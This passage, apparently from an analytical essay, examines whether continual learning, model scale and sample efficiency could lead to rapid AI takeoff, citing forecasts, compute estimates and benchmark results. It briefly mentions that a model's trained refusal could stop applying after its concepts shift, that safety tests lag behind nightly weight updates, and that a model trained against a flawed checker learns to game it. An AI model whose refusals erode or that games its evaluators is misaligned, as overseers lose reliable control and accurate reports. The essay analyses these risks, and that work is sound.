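Training on harmless topics such as typhoons and football can make a model more likely to make things up. Zheng and colleagues also asked their models questions that no model could answer, such as questions about details of the invented events that were not in the training data. The Llama model declined to answer 81% of them before training on the events and 69% afterwards. Mixing general material into the training data raised Llama's figure to 83%, but Olmo's, which had fallen from 77% to 63%, recovered only to 66%.

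A model's behaviour could also change because its concepts change. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* gives the example of a model that learns to interpret a dangerous request differently, so that its trained refusal no longer applies. It would be difficult to undo what the model learned. A developer can delete a line from a file of notes, but removing one specific fact from the weights without damaging the rest is still an open research problem.

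Suppose a full set of safety tests takes two weeks and the weights change every night. By the time the tests finished, the model would always be 14 updates past the version tested. A careful company would have to update less often or limit what the updates could change, and either change would slow learning on the job.

### One step or many?

If developers do solve these problems, the result will be more or less dangerous or disruptive depending partly on whether it comes all at once. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* makes the case for a sudden change. Leading models already know more than any person and learn quickly from their context windows, but nothing transfers that learning into their weights. A method that did so at full size would immediately benefit models that were already very capable. This unused potential is the "overhang" of the title.

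The essay compares the possible effect of online learning to that of reinforcement learning. METR measures the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is how long a skilled person would need. This length doubled about every seven months over six years, but roughly every four or five months from 2024, and many people attribute the faster pace to reinforcement learning. The comparison fits a gradual arrival of online learning better than a single leap, because reinforcement learning sped up progress over many successive models.

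Online learning would produce a leap only if developers found a method that works very well before they found one that works moderately well. Otherwise they will use the moderate version, scale it up and improve it in smaller steps. The published methods look more like gradual progress. Google's sleep method beat SEAL by only two or three points on the same test.

But small experiments may not show what a company could achieve by spending heavily. A reader of the overhang essay argues that the main bottleneck is data, and that Titans may already be capable of crude continual learning. Models train on books and PDFs, which seldom show someone failing, getting feedback and learning from it. If this reader is right, a company that collected enough records of people learning this way could make a sudden advance with an existing design.

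Patel expects continual learning to take many steps to develop. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he compares it to in-context learning, which was already impressive in GPT-3 but is still improving years later. He thought AI companies would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, and that it would be real but partial progress. He thought reaching human level might take another five to ten years.

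Patel also doubts that the first company to make progress would pull far ahead of its competitors. They would see roughly how the new feature worked and copy it. Experience would also bring diminishing returns, since the millionth copy of a model working as a consultant would rarely learn anything important that the other copies hadn't.

A reader who replied to Patel accepts that progress will be gradual but, like the co-author of *AI 2027*, expects automated programming to speed it up. The remaining 5 to 15 years of research might then take only one to three, which would require research to go about five times as fast. METR estimated a 1.9-fold speedup in the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models. If research on continual learning sped up as much, Patel's five to ten years would shrink to between two and a half and five.

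The same reader suggests that an AI company could learn continually even if no individual model did. Its agents could work together to automate adaptation and update every copy. They might need a thousand times as much practice as a person, but they could get it from tens of thousands of copies. The reader concedes that this would not work for winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand wars. The largest training runs pose a similar problem, since a company can afford very few.

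Herd worries that continual learning could go from useful but limited to good enough for a takeoff within a few months. This is compatible with Patel's forecast, which is about when a model will learn as well as a person, because a takeoff might require much less. A model that was poor at learning most jobs might still learn enough about AI research to speed it up. Herd wrote in response to the overhang essay that nobody knows how good continual learning has to be before it upsets current assumptions about safety and the rate of progress.

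Some people at AI companies expected faster progress. In August 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that it would be "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

Douglas's prediction does not appear to have come true, at least in public. Google's sleep method and the model that edited its own weights without training, described in The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), were both still research at the end of October. The business site Inc. Russia describes one product, a platform from the start-up Trajectory that retrains openly available models on feedback from customers' work and keeps people in control of the process. This is useful but closer to regular retraining than to a model that learns as it works. The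 more modest release that Patel expected from the leading companies is also hard to identify.

These companies may have better methods that they use only internally. "Satisfying" is also vague, so someone content with good notes and frequent new models might say that Douglas was right. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks developers need no separate solution, because if they keep scaling their systems, they will get something indistinguishable from human learning "for free".

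## Scale: larger models and more compute

Lambert's prediction that learning will come "for free" with scale is hard to test because scale can mean four things. A developer can use more compute for pretraining, for reinforcement learning, or for each answer the model gives. The developer can also build a model with more weights, up to the number its servers can hold.

### Pretraining compute

Researchers count training compute in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. For a language model,

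training compute ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens.

Active weights are the weights a model uses for a given token. Many large models send each token through only a small part of the network, so a model might have 10 trillion weights in total and use 1.3 trillion at a time. Training that model on 160 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations. Doubling the active weights takes about four times the compute, because a larger model also needs about twice as much text to make good use of its size.

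OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each generation of GPT, but GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow used Meta's Llama 3 models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute when little else changes. Meta had released eight of these models, of very different sizes, within eight months. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as this relationship predicted.

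But other methods of improving models had become cheaper. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model, and saw this as a disaster. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI then trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, though OpenAI probably spent more on the experiments leading up to GPT-5.

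GPT-5 was nevertheless much better than GPT-4.5. It scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 137.6 for GPT-4.5 and 126.2 for the original GPT-4. The index puts models on a common scale, using at least four scores for each from a pool of more than three dozen benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025*.

### Reinforcement-learning compute

Much of GPT-5's advantage came from training that teaches models to reason at length. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that this training lets a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a company could cut its pretraining spending from $200 million to $20 million while still spending $2 million on later training.

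Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best index score has risen by 14 points a year, while the best score among models not trained to reason has risen by only 6. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 after. Reinforcement learning is the obvious explanation, but it may not be the only one, because the estimated acceleration began five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1.

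Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in October 2025 that these gains had taken little compute only because developers started with little reinforcement learning. OpenAI's charts for o1 showed its score on a mathematics competition rising from about 33% to 66% as the compute used for reinforcement learning increased a hundredfold. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much compute.

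Reinforcement learning is inefficient partly because it yields little information. When a model pretrains on 20,000 tokens, it gets a correction for each one. When it spends 20,000 tokens trying to solve a problem and a checker marks the answer right or wrong, it learns at most one bit. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining.

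The effect of more reinforcement learning on the total cost of training depends on how much a company already does. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, doing ten times as much adds 9% to the total. If the two cost the same, doing ten times as much makes training 5.5 times as expensive. A chart from xAI suggested that the two costs were equal for Grok 4 in July 2025. Ord estimates that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning, which no company could afford.

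Nesov thinks developers will run short of reinforcement learning tasks before they run short of compute. He estimates that three months in a data centre drawing one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $3 billion and can produce about 300 trillion tokens. If a model attempts each task 16 times and writes 20,000 tokens per attempt, that is enough for about a billion tasks. People could not write that many by hand, so models would have to invent most of them and find ways to score the attempts. Inventing and scoring tasks is a large part of automated adaptation, so scaling up reinforcement learning may depend on an ability it was supposed to help produce.

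Ord's estimate is also less certain for a billion varied tasks than for more training on the current mix of tasks. The *ProRL* experiment suggested that variety matters, but it used only a small model.

### Compute spent while answering

Reinforcement learning also taught models to use much more compute per answer. Ord found that most of the improvement from the first reasoning models came from reasoning about 30 times as long. OpenAI's chart shows o1's score rising from about 20% to 80% with a hundredfold increase in compute per answer.

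A developer pays for training once but pays for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. If a company spends an extra $100 million on training and its model then answers ten billion questions, the extra training costs one cent per answer. If longer reasoning instead raises the cost of each answer from one cent to 30, the same ten billion answers cost an extra $2.9 billion, and the next ten billion add another $2.9 billion.

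For automated research, whether more reasoning per attempt is worth the money depends on how much it costs to check the results. Suppose one agent spends $100 on an attempt and succeeds 20% of the time, while another reasons a hundred times as much, spends $10,000, and succeeds 80% of the time. If attempts are independent and checking for success costs little, the first agent costs about $500 per success and the second about $12,500, so using the second would be wasteful. If an expert needs a week to judge each result, a company may still prefer the second, because fewer of its results are failures.

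Companies can avoid paying some of this cost repeatedly by training a model on answers that another model reached through long reasoning. Ord concluded more broadly that developers might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, as opposed to more time to think. The index shows no slowdown so far. It stood at 150.3 when he wrote and reached 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Ord could still be right, because part of the rise may come from longer reasoning, and the index doesn't adjust for the cost of an answer.

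### Memory in the servers

Nesov's hardware argument is about model size. Chips read a model's weights from high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to each chip. A large model must be split across many chips, which have to exchange data at every layer. Only chips within the same server or rack have connections fast enough to do this well.

Until recently, most AI companies used servers with eight chips and between 0.6 and 1.4 terabytes of this memory. A server with 0.64 terabytes can hold 640 billion weights if each weight takes half a byte and half the memory is left for users' attention caches. Two servers can hold 1.3 trillion, but each token then has to pass through one server after the other, and adding more servers soon makes the model too slow.

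*Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026) estimates that this limit was most severe in 2024. Companies had enough training compute to justify models with about 4.2 trillion weights, but their servers could run models with only 1.1 to 1.3 trillion at a reasonable speed. Slow models are also hard to improve with reinforcement learning, because they take a long time to produce the attempts they learn from.

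Newer systems largely remove the memory limit. NVIDIA's GB200 rack connects 72 chips with 14 terabytes of memory, its GB300 rack has 20 terabytes, and Google's Ironwood system has 49. By the same calculation, a GB300 rack could hold 20 trillion weights. Nesov estimates that a model with about 10 trillion weights would make the best use of the training compute available for 2026 models, so memory should no longer have limited their size.

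### Did models become much larger in 2026?

In 2025, Nesov expected the models of 2026 to be so large that Claude Opus 4 would seem small. Frontier models had shrunk since GPT-4. Erdil, in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, puts GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters and its successor GPT-4o at about 200 billion.

Announced and reported model sizes grew in 2026, though none comes near 10 trillion weights. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reports that xAI finished training a Grok model with 1.5 trillion weights, about three times as many as the model it then offered to users. *Она точно лучше Grok 4.5 и может обойти Kimi* (2026) ("It is definitely better than Grok 4.5 and may overtake Kimi") gives 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, which its developer Moonshot AI called the largest openly available model. Developers also still release smaller models. Meta's Muse Spark Open, released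 in October, has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion at a time, according to NVIDIA's *GB300 NVL72*.

The sizes of the leading closed models are unknown. Bojie Li, a researcher at the start-up Pine AI, tried to infer them from how many questions about obscure facts each model answered correctly, because a network can store only a limited number of facts per weight. He estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion weights. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* found a discrepancy in the scoring and 131 ambiguous or wrong questions out of 1,400, and correcting for these reduced the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. The paper treats the lower figure as unreliable too, and Li agrees that the method cannot yet reliably measure closed models. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Mythos 5 has 10 trillion weights, but his guess is close to the size he calculated for 2026 models in general, so it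 can't confirm his prediction.

A model's size would be weak evidence for premise 3 even if we knew it. Grok 4.5, with a reported 1.5 trillion weights, scores 153.9 on the index, almost 28 points more than GPT-4, which was probably slightly larger. Better data, better training and longer reasoning must account for most of the difference. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the training compute developers need to reach the same level of ability falls to about a sixth each year.

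### Chips, power and text

Nesov expects memory to allow far larger models in 2028, but he expects training compute and data to be tighter limits. He estimates that a leading AI company will have data centres drawing 10 gigawatts at the end of 2027, 17 a year later, 28 in 2029 and 40 in 2030. Annual growth would be 70%, 65% and then 43%, compared with about 200% recently. Companies also compete for components, and NVIDIA calls high-bandwidth memory the "most contested" component.

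Text may also run short. Nesov assumes that companies have 200 trillion unique tokens of training data, while making the best use of a 2028 model's compute would take 900 trillion, or 4.5 times as many. A company could make up the difference by repeating the data and building a larger model, since larger models learn more from each token. If it split the shortfall equally between the two, it would train on the data √4.5 ≈ 2.1 times and make the model 2.1 times as large as it otherwise would. The model would then have about 240 trillion weights, 24 times as many as Nesov's model for 2026.

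He expects this to improve ability only about as much as the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5, which came out roughly nine months apart. He expects the step from 2028 to 2031 to be smaller still. These are rough guesses about hardware that mostly does not exist yet, and they leave out new algorithms. But if they are about right, scale alone would improve models more slowly in the coming years than all methods together have recently.

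### What the index leaves out

The index's steady rise of 14 or 15 points a year can't show whether models are getting better at learning on the job, because most benchmarks measure what a model can do when it starts each problem afresh. If a benchmark has 500 questions and the software clears the context window after each, the model can't use anything from the first 499 to answer the last. A model that could learn very well from its work would therefore score the same as one that couldn't learn at all, if both started with the same abilities.

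Each new model may score higher because its developer trained it on more tasks like those in the benchmarks. In that case the developer, not the old model, learned from the old model's failures. Better in-context learning can also raise scores on problems that require a model to absorb a long document or recover from its own mistakes, but this learning happens within a single problem and spans hours of work at most. To measure learning over longer periods, researchers have to let a model keep its experience and check whether it does better on later tasks than on earlier ones, as Guan and colleagues did with sequences of 100 tasks.

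### Could scale produce learning over months?

Some advocates of scale think that the ability to learn on the job will emerge as models grow. Picking up a long document's notation and following its argument makes the rest of it easier to predict, so pretraining rewards models for learning as they read. Larger models tend to be better at this. If the trend continues, a large enough model with a long enough context might learn a job over several months with its weights unchanged.

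One forecaster who is fairly sympathetic to this view calls it the crux of the debate about scaling, but concedes that nobody has yet shown that scale alone can do it. The training data is a reason for doubt, because few documents record anyone's learning over months. A model would have to extend what it learned from books and conversations to much longer periods. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich's network learned a great deal from context, but its training was designed for that.

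Nesov expects a lot from larger models but doubts this route. He points out that in-context learning cannot bring a model to the level of the best chess players, while training can. One critic replies that chess may be an unfair test because it takes a lot of computation to learn by any method.

A newly invented board game would be a better test. Researchers would need several models that differed only in size, as the Llama 3 models nearly do, with the same training data and the same room for notes. Each would play for three months with frozen weights. If a small model's win rate rose from 40% on the first day to 50% after a week, a large one's rose from 60% to 70%, and both then stopped improving, scale would have improved the model's play but not its ability to learn. There would be strong evidence for scale if larger models kept improving for longer, with the small one levelling off after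 a week and the largest still discovering new strategies in the third month.

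## Learning from new data: few examples and unclear feedback

A model could keep a complete record of three months of playing such a board game and still play no better than it did after the first week. Lasting memory and online learning would let models keep more of their experience, but would not by themselves help them learn more from it. If learning from experience is the real weakness, premise 2 leaves out an important obstacle, and premise 4 relies on an ability that models lack.

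### Keeping a lesson and learning it

Sample efficiency is how much skill a learner gains from a given amount of data, and retention is how much of that skill it still has later. A story in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* helps distinguish them. A biologist told Patel over dinner that her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only resembled one. An AI researcher at the table replied that this was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy.

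Suppose that a new lab assistant can do this after seeing five labelled slides, while a model needs 5,000 but never forgets one. If the lab labels 20 slides a day, the assistant will be useful on the first morning, but the model will take 250 working days. By then the lab may be preparing its slides differently. A better memory would not help the model, because it already remembers every slide. It would help an assistant who learned from five slides but forgot them every weekend, though she could manage by keeping pictures of the five slides above her desk.

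Patel concluded that people are valuable at work because nobody has to build a training process for every small part of their jobs. The macrophage task, for example, depends on how one lab prepares its slides, and the biologist may have a different small task next week.

Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that researchers focused too long on catastrophic forgetting. According to the essay, larger models forget less, partly because the weight changes from training on different tasks overlap less. It says models are weakest at cumulative learning, in which earlier lessons make later ones easier. For example, a mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts picks up the next one faster. Language models have trained on a huge number of tasks, yet they can't reliably learn an entirely new field as efficiently as that preparation would suggest.

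### How much data people and models use

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a June 2026 essay from Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel estimates that a person who takes in about 2,000 words an hour will have encountered roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Patel calls this close to a million-fold difference, which is right for a model trained on 200 trillion tokens, but at 10 trillion the ratio is 50,000. *AI Learning Efficiency* gives a deliberately high estimate for young children. At 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day, a child would hear about 105 million words by the age of four, well after most children have begun to talk.

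These figures leave out what people see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that including them would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. If the person's total is 100 billion and the model's is 10 trillion, the model's is only 100 times larger. But he argues that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so the extra sensory data can't be what makes people intelligent.

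Others object that evolution served as pretraining for humans. Patel answers that the human genome is too small to store anything like a trained network. It holds about three gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while a leading model takes up terabytes. Evolution may still have given us very good rules for learning.

The comparison is also unfair because models learn much more than any person does. Nobody knows how much text a model would need to learn only what one adult knows. A lifetime total is also a poor measure of how quickly a learner who already knows a lot can pick up the next skill. People depend heavily on what they already know, as Dubey and colleagues showed in 2018 with a simple video game. When they disguised the ladders, monsters and other familiar objects, the time players needed to finish rose from less than two minutes to more than 20.

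For learning on the job, the amount of data needed to learn one more skill matters more than the total used over a lifetime. Patel argues that models do badly here too. An educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language, but AI companies employ at least hundreds of experts for each skill they add to a pretrained model. This suggests that models need many examples to learn a new skill, but a company that sells to millions of customers may buy far more examples than it needs.

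Larger models need less data to reach the same accuracy, so scale might seem to be the answer. Patel argues from the usual formula for prediction error that it isn't:

error = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

*N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and researchers fit the other terms to experiments. A developer who makes the best use of a fixed amount of compute chooses *N* and *D* so that *A*/*N*^α equals β/α times *B*/*D*^β. An infinitely large model would remove the term with *N*. The developer could then use less data until the error was back where it started, which would reduce the data needed by a factor of

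(1 + β/α)^(1/β).

Patel uses the values from the Chinchilla experiments, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which give a factor of about 8.5, and rounds it to ten. Both figures are far smaller than 50,000. But the formula describes pretraining with current methods, so we can't use it to predict how many examples a very large model would need to learn a new skill after pretraining. A different training method could also follow a different formula.

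### Practice and instructions

Patel came to this view through his own work. In his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he estimates that he had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools with language models to tidy up transcripts, choose clips to post and help write essays. Models should be good at these short, language-only tasks, but he rated the results five out of ten. His human editors had started out worse at some things but became extremely good by noticing many small things about what he and the audience liked. He could not find a way to make a model improve like that.

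He compares writing better prompts to an odd way of teaching the saxophone. A student makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. No student will learn the saxophone from these notes, however good they become, because playing depends on hearing what you play and adjusting.

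One critic replied that Patel had not tried very hard, since he could have put a large collection of his own edits into the context window at the start of every session. A developer can also restart the same model from the same state as often as she likes, which a saxophone teacher cannot do with a student, and the model can write programs to help itself. This is a fair criticism of how Patel spent his hundred hours. But someone still has to select the edits and notice which instructions fail, and the more of this the user does, the less the model learns for itself.

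AI companies can give models practice through reinforcement learning, but they have to build a training environment for each skill. An environment consists of tasks, tools for attempting them, and a way to score the attempts. Training works only if the model sometimes succeeds, so companies also pay experts to write examples. Patel found job listings for people to turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers to draft securities filings. The model may then attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

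Companies can afford this because they pay for the training once and use the result in billions of sessions. Patel accepts that the training, though inefficient, makes sense for common office work. It makes much less sense for a problem that comes up once, and AI research consists largely of such problems.

### How far practice carries over

If skills carried over well from one task to another, companies would need far fewer environments. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, says in Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". In his view, they are much worse at applying what they have learned to cases that differ from those they practised on, and he calls this a very fundamental problem.

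Sutskever imagines two students. One spends 10,000 hours on competitive programming, solving every available problem and memorizing the techniques. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel both expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever says models are an extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate variations. This could explain why a model that did brilliantly on tests could also introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

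He accepts that evolution may explain why people learn to see and move so easily. But people also reliably learn algebra and programming, which our ancestors didn't do, and this suggests to him that people have a better method of learning.

Sutskever offers examples rather than measurements, and his company exists to look for new methods. He also says the alternating bugs might instead occur because reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded. Since the interview, models have solved previously unsolved mathematical problems, so their training must carry over to some new cases. It may still carry over less than a person's would after the same amount of practice.

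### What agents gain from experience

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much agents improve with experience when they must discover things that were not in their training data. In one of the six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews with obscure table names. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for other products. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some columns change format, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. The other tasks involve software, radio signals, disease outbreaks, sales forecasts and poker. Experts checked that each task was realistic and that experience ought to help.

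A strong model may score well without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore ran each system twice, once normally and once with its memory wiped before every problem, and calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

An agent that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it has gained 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 25%.

The best system, which gained 25.4% on average, was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its earlier work kept in the context window and no special memory software. By the same formula, the agents that retained their context in Guan and colleagues' experiment gained about 22%. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with the full record but only 7.8% when it kept a notepad instead. ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, was the most expensive system and gained 8.6%.

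The more expensive models did not learn more. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5%, less than Sonnet, though their error ranges overlap. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2%, clearly less than the 16.4% of the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. This counts against the idea that learning on the job will emerge as models get better at everything else, although four models are too few to establish a trend.

The averages combine very different results across tasks. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, gained 65.1% on sales forecasts and 43.6% on the database. On the studies of disease outbreaks, the system that did best overall scored close to zero with or without experience, apparently because coincidental patterns in the data misled it.

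In the 2026 talk *Beyond Static Intelligence*, Asawa describes two typical failures. A model forecasting sales learned that its first forecast was too high, so it lowered the next one. When it learned that this was too low, it went back to the first forecast instead of trying a value in between. In the disease task, an agent with a notepad dismissed some useful notes that did apply, because it thought they came from a study that didn't.

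A lack of storage can't explain most of this shortfall, because the best system could read the record of its work and still captured only a quarter of the possible gain. Even an ideal learner would score below the maximum, since it has to explore at first, so 25% doesn't mean that models learn a quarter as well as people. Each task has at most 90 problems, and Asawa and colleagues tested no system that updates its weights. Developers have since released stronger models.

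### Feedback when nothing checks the answer

The database at least gives an agent clear and quick feedback. Research judgement is harder to learn because feedback takes months and can be misleading. A project may fail because of a bad idea, a bug in the code or bad luck. Suppose good judgement raises the share of successful projects from 20% to 30%. A company would need to run about 290 projects chosen with good judgement and 290 chosen without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

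No researcher completes that many projects in a career, yet some become good at choosing them, so they must be learning from more than final results. Patel suggested to Sutskever that young researchers learn from him by looking at his code and hearing how he thinks, without anyone scoring each step.

Sutskever's explanation is that people have a good value function, which estimates partway through a task how well it is going. A chess player who loses a piece doesn't have to finish the game to know she made a mistake. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps and learn nothing until it gets a score at the end. With a value function, a model that gives up on an approach after a thousand steps can learn at once not to try it in similar situations. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but he thinks the same results are possible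 without them, only more slowly.

It is hard to build a value function for research that is right often enough. Developers could train one on experts' opinions or on records of past projects, or they could use a language model as the judge. If the judge scores elaborate charts slightly too highly, a model trained on its scores will learn to produce them. According to Greenblatt, reinforcement learning works less well for models than learning from experience does for people mainly because models have this weakness in checking their own work and need more examples to learn. He thinks both are differences of degree and that models are improving at both.

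Nesov expects less from continual learning by itself. He thinks models acquire deep skills only through reinforcement learning, which people still have to prepare for each new skill. He therefore doubts that continual learning would make AI with general human abilities arrive as early as 2026–2028, though it might increase sales and help pay for larger data centres.

"Only" may be too strong, since a model can learn a skill by training on a better model's solutions. But there are no such solutions to copy if no model has the skill yet.

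### Can a model learn from its own output?

A model can produce unlimited text about research, so it might seem able to train itself without outside feedback. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that this can't work if the model merely imitates itself. Call the current model's probabilities *Q* and its successor's *R*. If the successor trains on the current model's output, its average error is

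*H*(*Q*) + *D*(*Q*‖*R*).

The first part depends only on the current model. The second measures how far the successor differs from the current model and is zero when they are identical, so the best possible successor is a copy. If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, a successor trained on unlimited samples of its answers will also be right 70% of the time.

With limited samples, the successor tends to get worse by giving less varied answers. Suppose each generation copies the frequencies in *n* samples from the last. Variety, measured as the chance that two random answers differ, then shrinks on average by a fraction 1/*n* each generation. With 100 samples per generation, only about 37% of the original variety is left on average after 100 generations. If an unusual answer doesn't appear in one generation's samples, no later generation can produce it.

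A related limit from information theory is that processing a model's data cannot increase the information they contain about the outside world. But a model can still discover useful things by working out what its data imply. For example, the factors of a large number follow from the number itself, though finding them may take years of computing. A model that trained on such results would become more useful without receiving anything new from outside.

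Self-training can also work when something other than the model decides which outputs to keep. Chess programs can improve by playing against themselves because the rules determine who won. A program's running time shows whether a change made it faster, a proof checker rejects invalid proofs, and an experiment's results can contradict the theory being tested. Zenil and colleagues accept these cases. They also correct an earlier claim that every round of training needs a fixed minimum share of outside data. In their simple model, outside data could make up half of the training data in the first round, a third in the second, a quarter in the third and so on. After 99 rounds, 1% of the original error would remain, even though the share of outside data would have fallen to 1%.

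The argument therefore rules out much less than the paper's subtitle, according to which self-improvement is "not near" without an added ability to build and test explicit models of the world. AI companies already train models using experiments and checks on their outputs, and Zenil and colleagues say that a neural network could count as having this ability. Their more important point is that recursive self-improvement may also require improving whatever judges the model's results. Unlike a chess program, which can always use the same definition of winning, a research model has to get better at deciding what counts as a good result. If it alone judges its results, it may become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

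### Training tasks made by the model

Patel considered an objection to his own argument. A smart enough model might use a few comments from a user to invent practice problems with checkable answers, or a whole environment for practicing what it does badly, and then train on them. To the user, it would seem to learn much as a person does. Patel thought this sounded "really hard" and was unsure how many kinds of task it would work for.

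Greenblatt is more hopeful. He thinks ordinary fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast tasks, and that a model could run this training itself. Companies just haven't made this feature easy to use. He expects models to make up for low sample efficiency by building many environments, using a lot of compute where feedback is scarce, and sharing what they learn among all copies. He therefore expects AI research to be fully automated before models learn from experience as efficiently as the best people do.

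This reply leaves a difficulty unresolved. Suppose Patel has 500 old podcast clips with their viewing figures. A model could train a checker to predict the figures, then practise choosing clips that the checker scores highly. If clips with famous guests did well, the checker might learn to reward famous names, and the model would learn to choose clips with famous guests whether or not the clips were interesting. New viewing figures would eventually reveal the mistake, but they would arrive a few at a time. SEAL, the most direct attempt at self-training described so far, avoided this difficulty because people supplied questions with correct answers.

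### Is AI research easier to learn than other work?

AI research may be one of the best fields for a model that learns inefficiently, because the model can run an experiment on a computer, measure the result and try again without waiting for patients or customers. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that a lack of data would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it. It predicts that AI will first match people at AI research, then improve rapidly at it inside a data centre, and only later become expert in thousands of other fields by working in them. A shortage of data on operating factory machines, for example, might delay AI in factories without delaying AI research.

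This is a strong reply for the parts of AI research that have a good measure of success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents got scores within about half an hour and made progress on all ten of their problems. But Kirgis and colleagues' agents, which could also run experiments, drew the wrong conclusions from small ones. A researcher can learn from a measurement whether a method worked in one test, but she still has to decide whether the test was fair, whether the result will hold for a much larger model, and whether the problem was worth solving. Companies can check predictions about their largest training runs only a few times a year.

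Patel also finds it very implausible that automated researchers could discover how to learn like people while lacking learning abilities that children have. But people have written chess programs that play better than they do, and a model with enough knowledge of mathematics and programming might likewise design a system that learns better than it does, especially if it could test thousands of designs. The search would probably involve many surprising failures, though, and a model that learned little from each failure would need far more attempts. In his June 2026 essay, Patel left open whether AI without human sample efficiency could solve the remaining research problems.

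### A missing method may not be far away

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a different kind of reply. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he supposes that language models do need a fundamentally new method and asks how long it would take to find one. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has already lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. In a simple version of the rule, if *t* years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance of waiting at least *s* more years for the next is

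*t*/(*t* + *s*).

Researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind language models, nine years before Alexander wrote. The formula gives a 25% chance of an equally important discovery within three years. It gives the same chance of a discovery as important as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, within about five years. Alexander notes that people who trust in language models expect human-level AI by roughly those dates anyway.

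He also expects companies to adopt a new method quickly. The first commercially successful chatbot appeared five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computers. If language models stopped improving, he thinks companies would spend a few months trying ideas they already had, and progress would then resume at its old pace.

The rule's estimate depends heavily on which past discovery the missing one resembles. Reasoning models date from 2024, so a discovery of that size would have a 25% chance of arriving within eight months. One as large as the multi-layer neural network, which Alexander dates to 1967, would have the same chance of arriving within about 20 years. For one the size of the transformer, the formula gives a 50% chance of waiting more than nine years and a 25% chance of waiting more than 27. The next major discovery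 also might not improve sample efficiency. Most of the discoveries on Alexander's list made models more capable without making them learn from as few examples as people do.

Alexander's argument is a good reason not to conclude that takeoff is decades away just because it needs a new method. It does little to support premise 3, that the methods are already known or close at hand. If he is right, takeoff could come soon even though that premise is false, but its date would depend on a discovery that nobody yet knows how to make.

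## Reliability on long tasks

An agent that fails often can't run research unattended, however skilled it is at its best. Someone can make this objection and still accept much of premise 1. The objection counts against premise 2, because the list of obstacles omits unreliability, and against premise 4, because a model would somehow have to learn to be reliable.

### How errors compound

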